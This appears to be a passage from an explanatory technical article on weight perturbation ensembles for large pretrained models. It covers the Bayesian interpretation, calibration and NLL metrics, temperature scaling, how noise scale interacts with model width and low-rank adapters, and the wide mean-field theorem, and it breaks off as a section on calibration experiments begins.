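# Weight perturbation in large pretrained models: robustness, uncertainty and the effect of model size

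## What weight perturbation is and how its benefits are measured

Weight perturbation adds small, usually random changes to a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each set of changes produces a slightly different model, so researchers can make many variants of one network without further training. They average the variants' predictions or measure how much the variants disagree, hoping to get probabilities that better match observed frequencies, warnings of likely errors, or predictions that hold up better under difficult conditions. How much large models benefit, and whether the benefit shrinks as models grow, are open questions.

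### From weights to probabilities

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The layers multiply the lists by matrices of weights. Attention layers mix information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers transform each position on its own. A final matrix produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

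pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A's logit is 2 higher than B's, A gets a probability of 0.88. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses the same notation for a classifier and for a language model that predicts the next token, which is why much of what follows comes from research on image classifiers and still applies to text.

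### The basic recipe

The recipe starts from a trained model with weights w. A program draws one random number for every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale, and adds it to the weight. It runs the altered model on the input and stores the output probabilities. Then it goes back to the original weights and repeats the procedure with fresh noise, until it has M sets of probabilities to average:

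wₘ = w + σεₘ

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

In these formulas, x is the input, y is a possible output, and εₘ is the m-th draw of noise before scaling. The M copies form a perturbation ensemble.

In the earlier two-answer question, again with invented numbers, the trained model's logit for A is 2 higher than for the other answer, which gives A a probability of 0.88. In three perturbed copies the difference is 2.6, 1.9 and −0.4, so A's probability is 0.93, 0.87 and 0.40, with an average of 0.73. Averaging the logits before applying the softmax would give 0.80, and a majority vote would return A without a probability, so the rule for combining the copies is part of the method. The spread from 0.40 to 0.93 also shows that a small change in the weights could reverse the answer, which can't be seen from the trained model's 0.88 alone.

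When the noise scale σ is very small, the copies agree and their average reproduces the original model, but when it is too large, they produce nonsense. The same σ can move the logits by different amounts depending on the network's size and layout. Some methods perturb only part of the network. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds noise only to the attention weights of a language model, and only along a few leading directions of each matrix, to limit computation.

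### The Bayesian reading

There is a theoretical case for averaging. In Bayesian statistics a finite set of training data D leaves many settings of the weights plausible, and the posterior p(w | D) is the probability distribution over those settings. The Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, equate the Bayesian prediction with that of an ensemble of infinitely many networks, which nobody can compute for a network of practical size. If the wₘ in the recipe were drawn from the posterior, p̄ would approximate the Bayesian prediction, more closely as M grew. Weight perturbation replaces the unknown posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights.

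*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) used weight noise as a regulariser, to stop a network from memorising its training examples. Noise limits how much information a weight can carry, so the method learned a mean and a variance for every weight, balancing the information needed to describe the weights against the extra errors that noise caused. This was an early form of variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution to match the true posterior as closely as possible. The exact calculations worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) replaced them with random sampling, which made the approach usable for most networks, and showed that ordinary training with weight noise was the special case in which the variances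 stay fixed. On a speech recogniser with about 140,000 weights, fixed noise lowered the phoneme error rate from 27.1% to 25.4%, and learned noise lowered it to 23.8%. Blundell and colleagues later developed a method that stores two numbers per weight instead of one and corrects a bias in Graves's gradient estimates.

Two methods that needed less computation followed, in June 2015 and December 2016. The first uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained this way already contains an approximate posterior. If dropout is left on after training and the network is run several times, the average of the outputs estimates the prediction and their spread estimates its uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable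 Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, abandoned the Bayesian derivation. They trained several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights on the same data in different orders, and averaged the predicted probabilities. These deep ensembles matched or beat the approximate Bayesian methods of the time.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also raised an objection to the Bayesian account of dropout that applies at least as strongly to weight perturbation. Any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, and a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. A true posterior narrows as data accumulate and is wide for weights that the data hardly constrain. Noise with a single hand-picked σ has neither property. It also explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, whereas separately trained networks can settle in quite different ones.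 In *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025) offer a proof that weight noise approximates Bayesian inference, but it covers only networks trained with the noise. When noise is added to a model after training, it is an assumption that the perturbed weights approximate a posterior, and the method has to be judged by its predictions.

### Four uses of weight noise

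The literature applies the phrase "weight noise" to several procedures, and a good result for one of them is poor evidence for another.

To add noise during training, the program draws fresh noise at each step, so the network has to learn weights that work even when slightly wrong. The program stops adding noise after training. Graves tested his networks without it, and the gains quoted above are for single, noise-free models.

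The basic method, and the main subject here, is to add noise to a model's weights after training. It works on any model whose weights are available. Its drawbacks, according to Yuan and colleagues, are that results depend heavily on which pretrained model is used and that the noise level has to be tuned by trial and error. Their own method adds noise both during training and when the model is used.

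At each training step, *worst-case perturbation* looks for the small change to the weights that would raise the training error most, rather than making a random change. It then updates the weights to lower the error at that perturbed point. The best-known version is sharpness-aware minimisation. The aim is a "flat" solution, where nearby weights do nearly as well. The result is one ordinary model, with nothing to average.

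Zhang and colleagues use noise only to score an answer. The unperturbed model writes its solution to a mathematics problem, and perturbed copies then compute probabilities for each token of that text. The disagreement between the copies, summed over tokens, is the uncertainty score. Because the noise does not change the text, any improvement in accuracy has to come from how the scores are used, such as picking the most certain of several solutions.

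Noise can also be added to parts of the computation other than the weights. Input noise alters the data, for instance by adding grain to a photograph. Activation noise alters the intermediate results passed between layers and can differ for every token, whereas one draw of weight noise usually gives a single altered model that treats all its inputs consistently. Logit noise alters only the final scores, so it gives no information about the earlier layers. Dropout can be described as either activation noise or weight noise, since switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a column of weights to zero. The ordinary randomness of a chatbot is different from all of these because it comes from drawing the next token from fixed probabilities.

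### Splitting the uncertainty

If the copies are samples from a posterior, their outputs allow a division of the total uncertainty into two parts. Entropy, H, measures how spread out a probability distribution is; for two outcomes it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even chance). The identity that Zhang and colleagues use is

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + I

with pₘ for the probabilities of copy m. On the left is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual copies, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty: uncertainty in the outcome itself, which no amount of data would remove. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the output and the weights. It stands for epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, and it is zero exactly when all copies give the same probabilities.

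The probabilities in the earlier example (0.93, 0.87 and 0.40) give a total uncertainty of 0.836 bits, of which 0.631 are aleatoric and 0.205 epistemic. If all three copies gave 0.73, the total would be the same, but none of it would be epistemic. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a request to name a city in the UK. A model with unlimited training data would still spread its probability over many cities, because many answers are correct.

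The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that vague prompts, random decoding and several valid wordings of one answer affect both parts at once, and they treat the distinction as an approximation. With weight perturbation, a larger σ also generally produces more disagreement, so the absolute size of I reflects the experimenter's choice of σ as well as the model's ignorance. It is safer to compare inputs at the same σ.

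### Calibration, likelihood and error detection

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weighting each gap by the group's share of the predictions:

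ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

The table works through ten invented answers to two-option questions, with the wrong answers in italics.

| Group | Confidence of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.89, *0.80* | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.70, *0.62*, *0.58*, 0.56, *0.54* | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Both groups are overconfident, but the ECE would be the same if both were underconfident by the same amounts. The result depends on where the boundaries between groups fall, and a real test needs far more than five answers per group.

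A model can have a low ECE and still make useless predictions. For example, a model that gives 50% to every answer on a balanced set of two-option questions is perfectly calibrated. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a stricter measure. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Using natural logarithms, the NLL is 0.55 for the ten answers, compared with 0.69 for a constant 50%. The wrong answer at 0.80 confidence contributes more than a quarter of the sum because the NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

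Someone deciding which answers to check needs to rank them by uncertainty. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the uncertainty score is one minus confidence, the wrong answer has the higher score in 20 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

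### Temperature scaling

Any claim that noise improves calibration should be tested against temperature scaling, a very simple alternative that divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 on a two-option question falls to 0.75. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too. Researchers usually choose T by minimising the NLL on held-out examples with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox, and show that the fit is an easy problem with one solution as long as the held-out set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the fit drives T towards zero, so a small set that the model happens to answer correctly can make an overconfident model even more overconfident.

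Guo and colleagues made the method popular. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and fitting it took a fraction of a second. Some of their other findings, including that bigger networks were worse calibrated, are specific to the networks of 2017. Mattei and Loureiro, citing work from 2025, describe language models as fairly well calibrated after pretraining, and say that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in written steps) later make calibration worse. Abbasli and colleagues found that smaller language models needed correction more than larger ones.

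Averaging perturbed copies of a model that disagree tends to lower confidence, and so does raising the temperature. If a perturbation ensemble has a lower ECE than an uncorrected, overconfident model, temperature scaling alone might therefore have given the same improvement. A fair test gives the ensemble and the single model each its own temperature. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) similarly applies temperature scaling before comparing models, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences. Comparing AUROC also helps, because on two-option questions changing the temperature cannot change how answers rank by confidence. The AUROC for the ten answers therefore stays at 0.83 whatever T is. An ensemble can reorder the answers, so it could improve AUROC where temperature scaling cannot.

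### Three kinds of robustness

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature. The first is robustness to shifted data, such as photographs from a different camera or questions from an unfamiliar field. Accuracy and calibration both tend to get worse on such data, and a temperature fitted on the old data may no longer suit the new. A good model stays accurate or at least becomes less confident. Gal and Ghahramani explain that a single network often does neither because, far from its training data, it still computes one set of logits, which the softmax can turn into a probability close to 1. Networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which makes their averaged prediction less confident. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks produced by small random perturbations disagree on the right inputs.

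Robustness to hostile inputs is a separate property. An attacker computes which tiny change to an input would raise the model's error most, and applies it. An altered picture may look identical to a person. Random noise of the same size does far less harm, so a model can stay accurate under ordinary shifts and still fail under attack. Researchers usually measure this robustness as accuracy under attacks limited to a stated maximum size of change.

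Finally, faulty memory, imprecise hardware or storage in fewer bits can damage the weights themselves. Experimenters imitate this by adding noise to a single copy of the model, rather than an ensemble, and recording its accuracy as σ rises. Robustness to this damage can make averaging perturbed copies less useful. If a model's outputs hardly change when its weights do, its perturbed copies will hardly disagree, and averaging them will return roughly the original prediction.

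### Why cheapness matters

Deep ensembles are a natural standard of comparison for weight perturbation, but an ensemble of five networks requires five full training runs and storage for five sets of weights. This is inconvenient for small image classifiers and rarely feasible for large language models. Abbasli and colleagues list both deep ensembles and fully Bayesian networks as impractical at that scale. Even storing a variance for each weight would double the size of the model. A perturbation ensemble needs one trained model and a random number generator, and a program can recreate each perturbed copy from a short seed instead of storing it.

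Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a middle way. It freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Several adapters on one frozen model therefore take few resources to train and store. The same is true of a Bayesian adapter, which gives the adapter's weights a probability distribution instead of single values. In two such methods that Zhang and colleagues describe, the entries of A follow normal distributions while B stays fixed. But each sampled copy still needs its own run through the model, so ten copies take roughly ten times the computation of one, whether the noise is in the full matrices or in an adapter.

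## Mathematical analysis: what random noise in the weights does to a prediction

Running ten perturbed copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, but when the noise is small, a few formulas predict roughly how the copies will behave. They show when averaging lowers a model's confidence, when it lowers the loss, and why the same σ can have little effect on one model and a large effect on another.

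### From noise in the weights to noise in the logits

A small change to the weights changes the logits roughly in proportion. Let z(w) be the list of logits for one input. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, with one row per logit and one column per weight. Then

z(w + σε) ≈ z(w) + σJε

The entries of ε are independent normal variables, and each entry of the shift σJε is a weighted sum of them, so the shift is also normal, with mean zero and covariance matrix σ²JJᵀ. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of each logit's shift, and the other entries show which logits tend to rise and fall together. J depends on the input, so the same noise can move the logits a lot on one question and hardly at all on another.

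Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) trace the shift through a transformer in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total held as a list of numbers. Adding a noise matrix Δ to the weights that write to this stream changes the stream by Δa, where a is the list of numbers those weights multiply. The final normalisation and the output matrix turn that change into a logit shift. Noise in the attention weights that determine which positions to draw on must first pass through a softmax, which can weaken it. The approximation also helps explain why noise added directly to the logits can replace weight noise in some searches for better models.

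Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They drew 32 sets of noise, computed σJε exactly for each, and compared the result with the perturbed model's actual logits along fixed texts. Where the noise changed the top-scoring token, the linear formula gave the same new token in 97.5% of cases at σ = 0.00025 and 89.7% at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. So in this model the formula is a good guide at a noise scale of about 0.001 and a poor one at several times that. Because the texts were fixed, the test did not measure the errors that can build up when a model writes its own text and one changed token affects everything after it.

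### A temperature that depends on the input

With two possible answers, the prediction depends only on the difference z between their logits. The trained model gives its preferred answer a probability of sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let d be the list of derivatives of z with respect to the weights. Across the perturbed copies, z is normally distributed with standard deviation s = σ‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

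The average of a sigmoid over a normal distribution has no exact formula. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation that they credit to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) and to MacKay (1992). It replaces the sigmoid with Φ(z√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the factor √(π/8) gives both curves the same slope at zero. The average of Φ does have an exact formula, Φ(z/√(8/π + s²)), and converting this back to a sigmoid gives

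average probability ≈ sigmoid( z / √(1 + πs²/8) )

The denominator works like the T of temperature scaling, except that it varies with the input, because s does. For z = 3 and s = 2 it is √2.57, or about 1.60, which reduces the logit difference from 3 to 1.87 and the confidence from 0.95 to about 0.87. The chosen answer stays the same, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign. But about 7% of the individual copies give the other answer, because their shift is below −3, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

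The table compares this question with two others, again with invented numbers.

| Question | z | s | Confidence before averaging | Effective temperature | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

Question 1 ranks above question 3 in confidence before averaging and below it afterwards. This kind of reordering could raise the AUROC. If s were the same for every input, averaging would be equivalent to temperature scaling but require much more computation.

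The reordering helps only if s is larger on questions the model gets wrong. Kristiadi and colleagues have a reason to expect this because they use a Laplace approximation, which sets the spread of the weights from the curvature of the training loss and so adds little noise in directions that the data constrain tightly. With one σ for all weights, s measures only how sensitive the answer is to the weights, and we need experiments to determine whether sensitive answers are more often wrong.

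Kristiadi and colleagues prove a stronger result for inputs far from the training data. They study yes/no networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As an input to such a network is scaled up, z generally grows in proportion and the network's confidence approaches 1, whatever fixed temperature the user applies. But s grows too, which keeps the averaged confidence below a limit that is less than 1. With z = 30 and s = 20, the averaged confidence is 0.92, while the trained network's is practically 1. Noise in the last layer alone is enough to produce such a limit. The proof does not directly apply to transformers, because they rescale their internal values at every layer.

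### Several options, and votes instead of probabilities

With three or more options, averaging predictions over noisy copies of a model can change the answer even when the linear approximation is exact. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the noise affects only B's logit, raising it by 2 in one copy and lowering it by 2 in another. B's probability is 0.78 in the first copy and 0.06 in the second, an average of 0.42, while A's is 0.11 and 0.49, an average of 0.30. B overtakes A only because its logit is less stable. This can correct a mistake or introduce one. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) applies a version of the sigmoid formula to several classes and cites earlier work that found it accurate, but the guarantee that the answer stays the same covers only two classes.

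Counting votes gives different numbers from averaging probabilities. The share of copies that choose the preferred answer is Φ(z/s). For z = 3 and s = 2, this is 93%, while the average probability is 0.87. As s approaches zero, the share approaches 100% however slight the trained model's preference, because each copy counts as one vote whatever its probabilities. Dufour and colleagues work out the case of independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on each logit. For two nearly tied tokens, the vote shares are close to the probabilities of ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.83σ. When the gap is large, noise picks the lower-scoring token much less often than sampling would.

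### What noise costs, and what averaging gives back

Lower confidence is an improvement only if the model was overconfident, so the next step is to work out the effect on the loss. Let L(w) be the average NLL over a set of examples, g its gradient (the list of first derivatives with respect to the weights) and H its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). To second order,

L(w + σε) ≈ L(w) + σgᵀε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

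On average over the noise, the gradient term disappears, because a step in any direction is as likely as its opposite. The average of εᵀHε is the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries, so

average loss of one copy ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

Near a minimum of the loss, the trace is positive, so a perturbed copy is worse than the original on average. For example, with a trace of 10,000, the extra loss is 0.005 at σ = 0.001 and 0.02 at σ = 0.002.

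Averaging the copies' predictions recovers part of this loss, and sometimes more than all of it. The function −log p is convex: it curves upward, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. This is Jensen's inequality, and for the probabilities pₘ that M copies give to the correct answer, it means

−log( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ ( −log pₘ )

The ensemble's averaged prediction therefore never has a higher NLL than the average member, but it can have a higher NLL than the trained model. In the previous section's example, the trained model gave A a probability of 0.88 and the copies gave 0.93, 0.87 and 0.40, an average of 0.73. If A is correct, the NLL is 0.38 for the average member, 0.31 for the ensemble and 0.13 for the trained model. If A is wrong, it is 1.74 for the average member, 1.32 for the ensemble and 2.13 for the trained model. Over many questions like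 this one, the ensemble has a lower average NLL than the trained model if A is correct less than about 81% of the time.

Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2020), in *PEP*, combine the cost and the gain in one formula. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i alone. The copies' losses on that example vary with a variance of about σ²‖gᵢ‖², and Jensen's inequality gives back about half of this variance. The whole change from averaging, again to second order, is

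change in NLL ≈ (σ²/2) [ tr(H) − average of ‖gᵢ‖² ]

Small noise lowers the ensemble's NLL if the squared gradients exceed the trace, and raises it if the trace is larger. In the first case, the best σ is above zero, and the NLL must eventually rise again as σ grows because large noise ruins every copy's predictions. When the model's probabilities match the true ones, the two terms cancel on average.

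For two-option questions the formula has a simple meaning. Let p be the model's confidence in its preferred answer and q the true proportion of such answers that are correct. If z responds linearly to the weights,

gain in NLL ≈ (s²/2) (p − q)(2p − 1)

Since p is above one half, the gain is positive when p exceeds q, that is, when the model is overconfident. With p = 0.95, q = 0.85 and s = 0.5, the gain is 0.011. If p equals q on every question, the best σ is zero, because moving a correct probability can only raise the expected NLL. If the model is underconfident on every question, noise that lowers its confidence further also raises the expected NLL. But the factor s² gives more weight to sensitive questions, so a model that is well calibrated overall can still gain from noise if it is overconfident on those questions.

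A result from Mehrtash and colleagues suggests that averaging perturbed copies of a network can do more than soften its confidence. InceptionV3, an older image classifier with 1,000 classes, was underconfident overall, with a best temperature of 0.91, which sharpens predictions. Averaging perturbed copies normally softens predictions, yet it reduced the model's NLL from 0.994 to 0.950, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.975. The error rate also fell, from 22.96% to 22.26%, so the noise must have changed some answers. Several single copies had a better likelihood on the validation images than the trained network, which suggests that the trained weights were not the best for new images. Mehrtash and colleagues conjecture that this is typical of overfitted models, for which H can have a small or even negative trace on new data, and that models without overfitting have little to gain.

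They chose σ by maximising the ensemble's likelihood on validation data, a procedure that can return zero. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, instead take the largest σ at which the average loss of the perturbed copies stays within a tolerance, typically 0.3% of the original loss. In the quadratic approximation this gives

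σ = √( 2 × tolerance / tr(H) )

The method adapts the noise to the model's curvature and needs no separate validation set. Shi and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a form of variational inference under conditions that include the loss being convex in σ near zero. However, the method returns a positive σ even for a perfectly calibrated model, whose best σ is zero. The tolerance limits the damage to individual copies, but the method does not test whether averaging them helps.

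### The same σ in models of different width

If we add independent noise of scale σ to the weights of a layer with n inputs, each of order 1, the noise in each output is a sum of n independent terms, each with variance of about σ². The variances add up to about nσ², so the standard deviation is about σ√n. For σ = 0.005, this is about 0.16 when n = 1,024 and 0.45 when n = 8,192.

The layer's useful signal doesn't grow in the same way. Model builders commonly start training with weights whose typical size is 1/√n, to keep the outputs of order 1 at any width. A typical weight is then about 0.031 in the narrower layer and 0.011 in the wider one, so the same σ is 16% of a typical weight in the first and 45% in the second. To disturb both layers equally, an experimenter would have to reduce σ in proportion to 1/√n, from 0.005 in the narrower layer to about 0.0018 in the wider one.

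A comparison that keeps σ constant across models of different widths therefore changes both the model and the effective strength of the noise. In their main comparison, Dufour and colleagues used σ = 0.001 for full-weight noise in models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so by this calculation they disturbed the larger models more. Tuning σ separately for each model reduces the problem, but the σ values still cannot be compared across models.

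The calculation is idealised. Real inputs to a layer vary widely in size, trained weights differ from their starting values, and later layers can dampen or amplify the noise. The calculation also describes the disturbance to one layer, not the effect on the model's answers. For the answers, there is evidence in the other direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that larger models tolerate more random noise before their benchmark scores drop.

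### Full-rank and low-rank noise

Independent noise in every weight of a matrix has full rank, so it can push the layer's output in any direction, while noise in a low-rank adapter can't. Shi and colleagues show that for an adapter of rank r, their noise has variance σ² in each of r output directions and none in the others.

In a square layer with n inputs of order 1 and n outputs, full-rank noise adds σ√n to each output, so the noise vector has a length of about σ√n × √n = σn. Rank-r noise adds σ√n in only r directions, for a length of σ√n × √r. The ratio of the second length to the first is √(r/n), or 0.044 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8. With σ = 0.005, the lengths are about 20 and 0.9, and the low-rank noise would need a σ about 23 times as large to match the full-rank noise.

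The ratio compares only the amount of noise. Low-rank noise is as strong as full-rank noise within its r directions, and fine-tuning used these directions to change the model's behaviour, so they may affect the answers more than the average direction does. The effect also depends on where the noise is added. In an adapter BA, noise in A passes through B, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the noise in each direction by B's stretching factor (its singular value), so that σ refers to the full weight matrix. Without this correction, the same σ in A could cause a larger or smaller disturbance, depending on how large the entries of B grew in training.

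### Why most random directions barely change the function

To first order, a weight perturbation changes a logit difference z only through its component along the gradient d. In a model with D weights, a perturbation of length R shifts z by R‖d‖ if it points along d. If it points in a random direction, only about 1/√D of its length lies along d, so the typical shift is R‖d‖/√D. For 7 billion weights, √D is about 84,000, so a random perturbation typically has about 1/84,000 of the effect of the worst one of equal length.

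A random perturbation of length R raises the loss by about R²/2 times the average curvature over all directions, tr(H)/D. A perturbation of the same length along the most sharply curved direction raises it by about R²/2 times the largest curvature. Earlier work that Mehrtash and colleagues cite found that networks have a large number of directions with curvature near zero, so the average can be far below the maximum.

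Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the most damaging ones in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They measured scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. As they moved the weights in a random direction, the scores stayed nearly level up to some distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. When they used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, with perturbations of the same length, all scores collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Some fine-tuning directions gave results between these two.

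For Qwen2.5-7B and the benchmark of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues state with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the score completely unchanged at σ = 0.01. A random sample of directions is enough to support such a statement. If only 90% of directions left the score unchanged, 44 randomly drawn directions would all do so less than 1% of the time.

The flatness depends on pass-or-fail scoring. When Chen and colleagues used likelihood-based measures instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. Even inside the basin, the wording of the generated answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. Noise can therefore change a model's probabilities without changing its score, and methods that aim to improve calibration need this kind of noise.

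The linear argument also can't fully explain flatness at σ = 0.01, which is well above the range where Dufour and colleagues found the approximation accurate for OLMo. Chen and colleagues suggest that training itself favours flat regions.

### When very wide Bayesian networks ignore their data

A theorem about width seems at first to rule out independent weight noise in large models altogether. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, studied the common form of variational inference in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution, with a learned mean and variance. Researchers call this a mean-field approximation. Training maximises

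fit to the data − KL(Q, P)

where Q is the learned distribution over the weights, P is the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing any data), and the KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. With standard normal priors, moving a weight's mean from 0 to μ costs μ²/2.

The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any fixed depth under several conditions. Each weight has a standard normal prior, and the network divides the sums in its hidden and output layers by √M, where M is the width. The activation function is odd, so that φ(−x) = −φ(x), as for tanh, and its slope has an upper limit. The outcomes are numbers with normal noise of fixed variance, and the dataset stays the same as M grows. As M grows, the predictions of the best possible Q then converge to those of the prior, so in the limit the network has learned nothing from the data. The exact posterior's predictions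 instead converge to those of a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) that does use the data.

The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow for one hidden layer.

1. Under the prior, the expected output is zero, because positive and negative values of an odd activation cancel. To make it non-zero, Q has to move the means of the weights in both layers, and each move adds to the KL divergence. Coker and colleagues show that the expected output can't exceed a constant times KL(Q, P)/√M. A similar bound limits how far the variance of the output can move from its value under the prior.
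2. The best Q must score at least as well as the prior itself, which has a KL divergence of zero. A fixed dataset offers only a limited improvement in fit, so the KL divergence of the best Q stays below a limit that doesn't depend on M. Combined with the first step, this forces the expected output towards zero as the width grows.
3. With normal noise on the outcomes, the fit depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions. Both converge to their values under the prior, so the improvement in fit vanishes. A positive KL divergence would then be a cost without a benefit, and it must shrink to zero as well.

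Width is a disadvantage here because the minimum KL divergence needed for a given expected output grows with width, while the possible gain from fitting the data is limited and stays the same. For an input of typical size, the bound on the expected output with one hidden layer of width M is about 4 × KL/√M, so an expected output of 1 requires a KL divergence of at least √M/4. This minimum is 8 at a width of 1,024 and 250 at a width of one million.

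Coker and colleagues confirmed the effect on small problems. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two data points with values of −1 and +1. Above a width of about 1,000, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's. They acknowledged that their bounds are too loose to be useful at the widths people normally train. For any activation that isn't odd, including ReLU, they constructed a dataset on which the best Q does not revert to the prior. Their results with ReLU were mixed, although wider networks still tended to fit the data worse.

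The theorem does not transfer directly to small noise around pretrained weights, mainly because its KL penalty pulls the means towards zero, which prevents the network from learning what it otherwise could. A perturbation ensemble has no such penalty, so its means stay at the trained weights and keep what the model learned. The noise is also much smaller. In the usual notation, without the division by √M, the theorem's prior has a standard deviation of 1/√M for each weight, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Noise with σ = 0.001 is about 6% of that.

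The other conditions fit large language models badly too. Modern transformers mostly use activation functions that aren't odd, and they predict tokens rather than numbers with normally distributed noise. For yes/no outcomes, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge. Their argument also requires the width M to grow faster than N^(L+1), where N is the number of training examples and L is the number of hidden layers. Even 1,000 examples and one hidden layer therefore call for a width far above one million. Large language models have widths in the thousands and are trained on trillions of tokens.

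The theorem weakens one theoretical argument for weight noise. Yuan and colleagues justify noise during training as approximate inference on a Gaussian process, relying on the fact that very wide Bayesian networks become Gaussian processes. Coker and colleagues show that in the same wide-network limit, the exact posterior and its best approximation with independent weights can give completely different predictions. A formal link between weight noise and Bayesian inference therefore doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates.

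## Calibration experiments on fine-tuned models

Averaging perturbed copies of a model lowers the loss when the model is overconfident, and fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset often makes it overconfident. Most calibration experiments with weight noise therefore start from a LoRA adapter trained on a few hundred or a few thousand multiple-choice questions. They build on earlier work with image classifiers.

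### One noise scale for a whole network

Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation (PEP) is the basic recipe with a σ chosen on held-out data. In 2020, Mehrtash and colleagues applied it to six existing classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They added noise to every convolutional layer (which scans an image for local patterns) and chose the σ that gave five copies together the highest likelihood on 5,000 images. Then they tested ten copies on another 45,000 images. The best σ was between 0.001 and 0.003 for all six networks.

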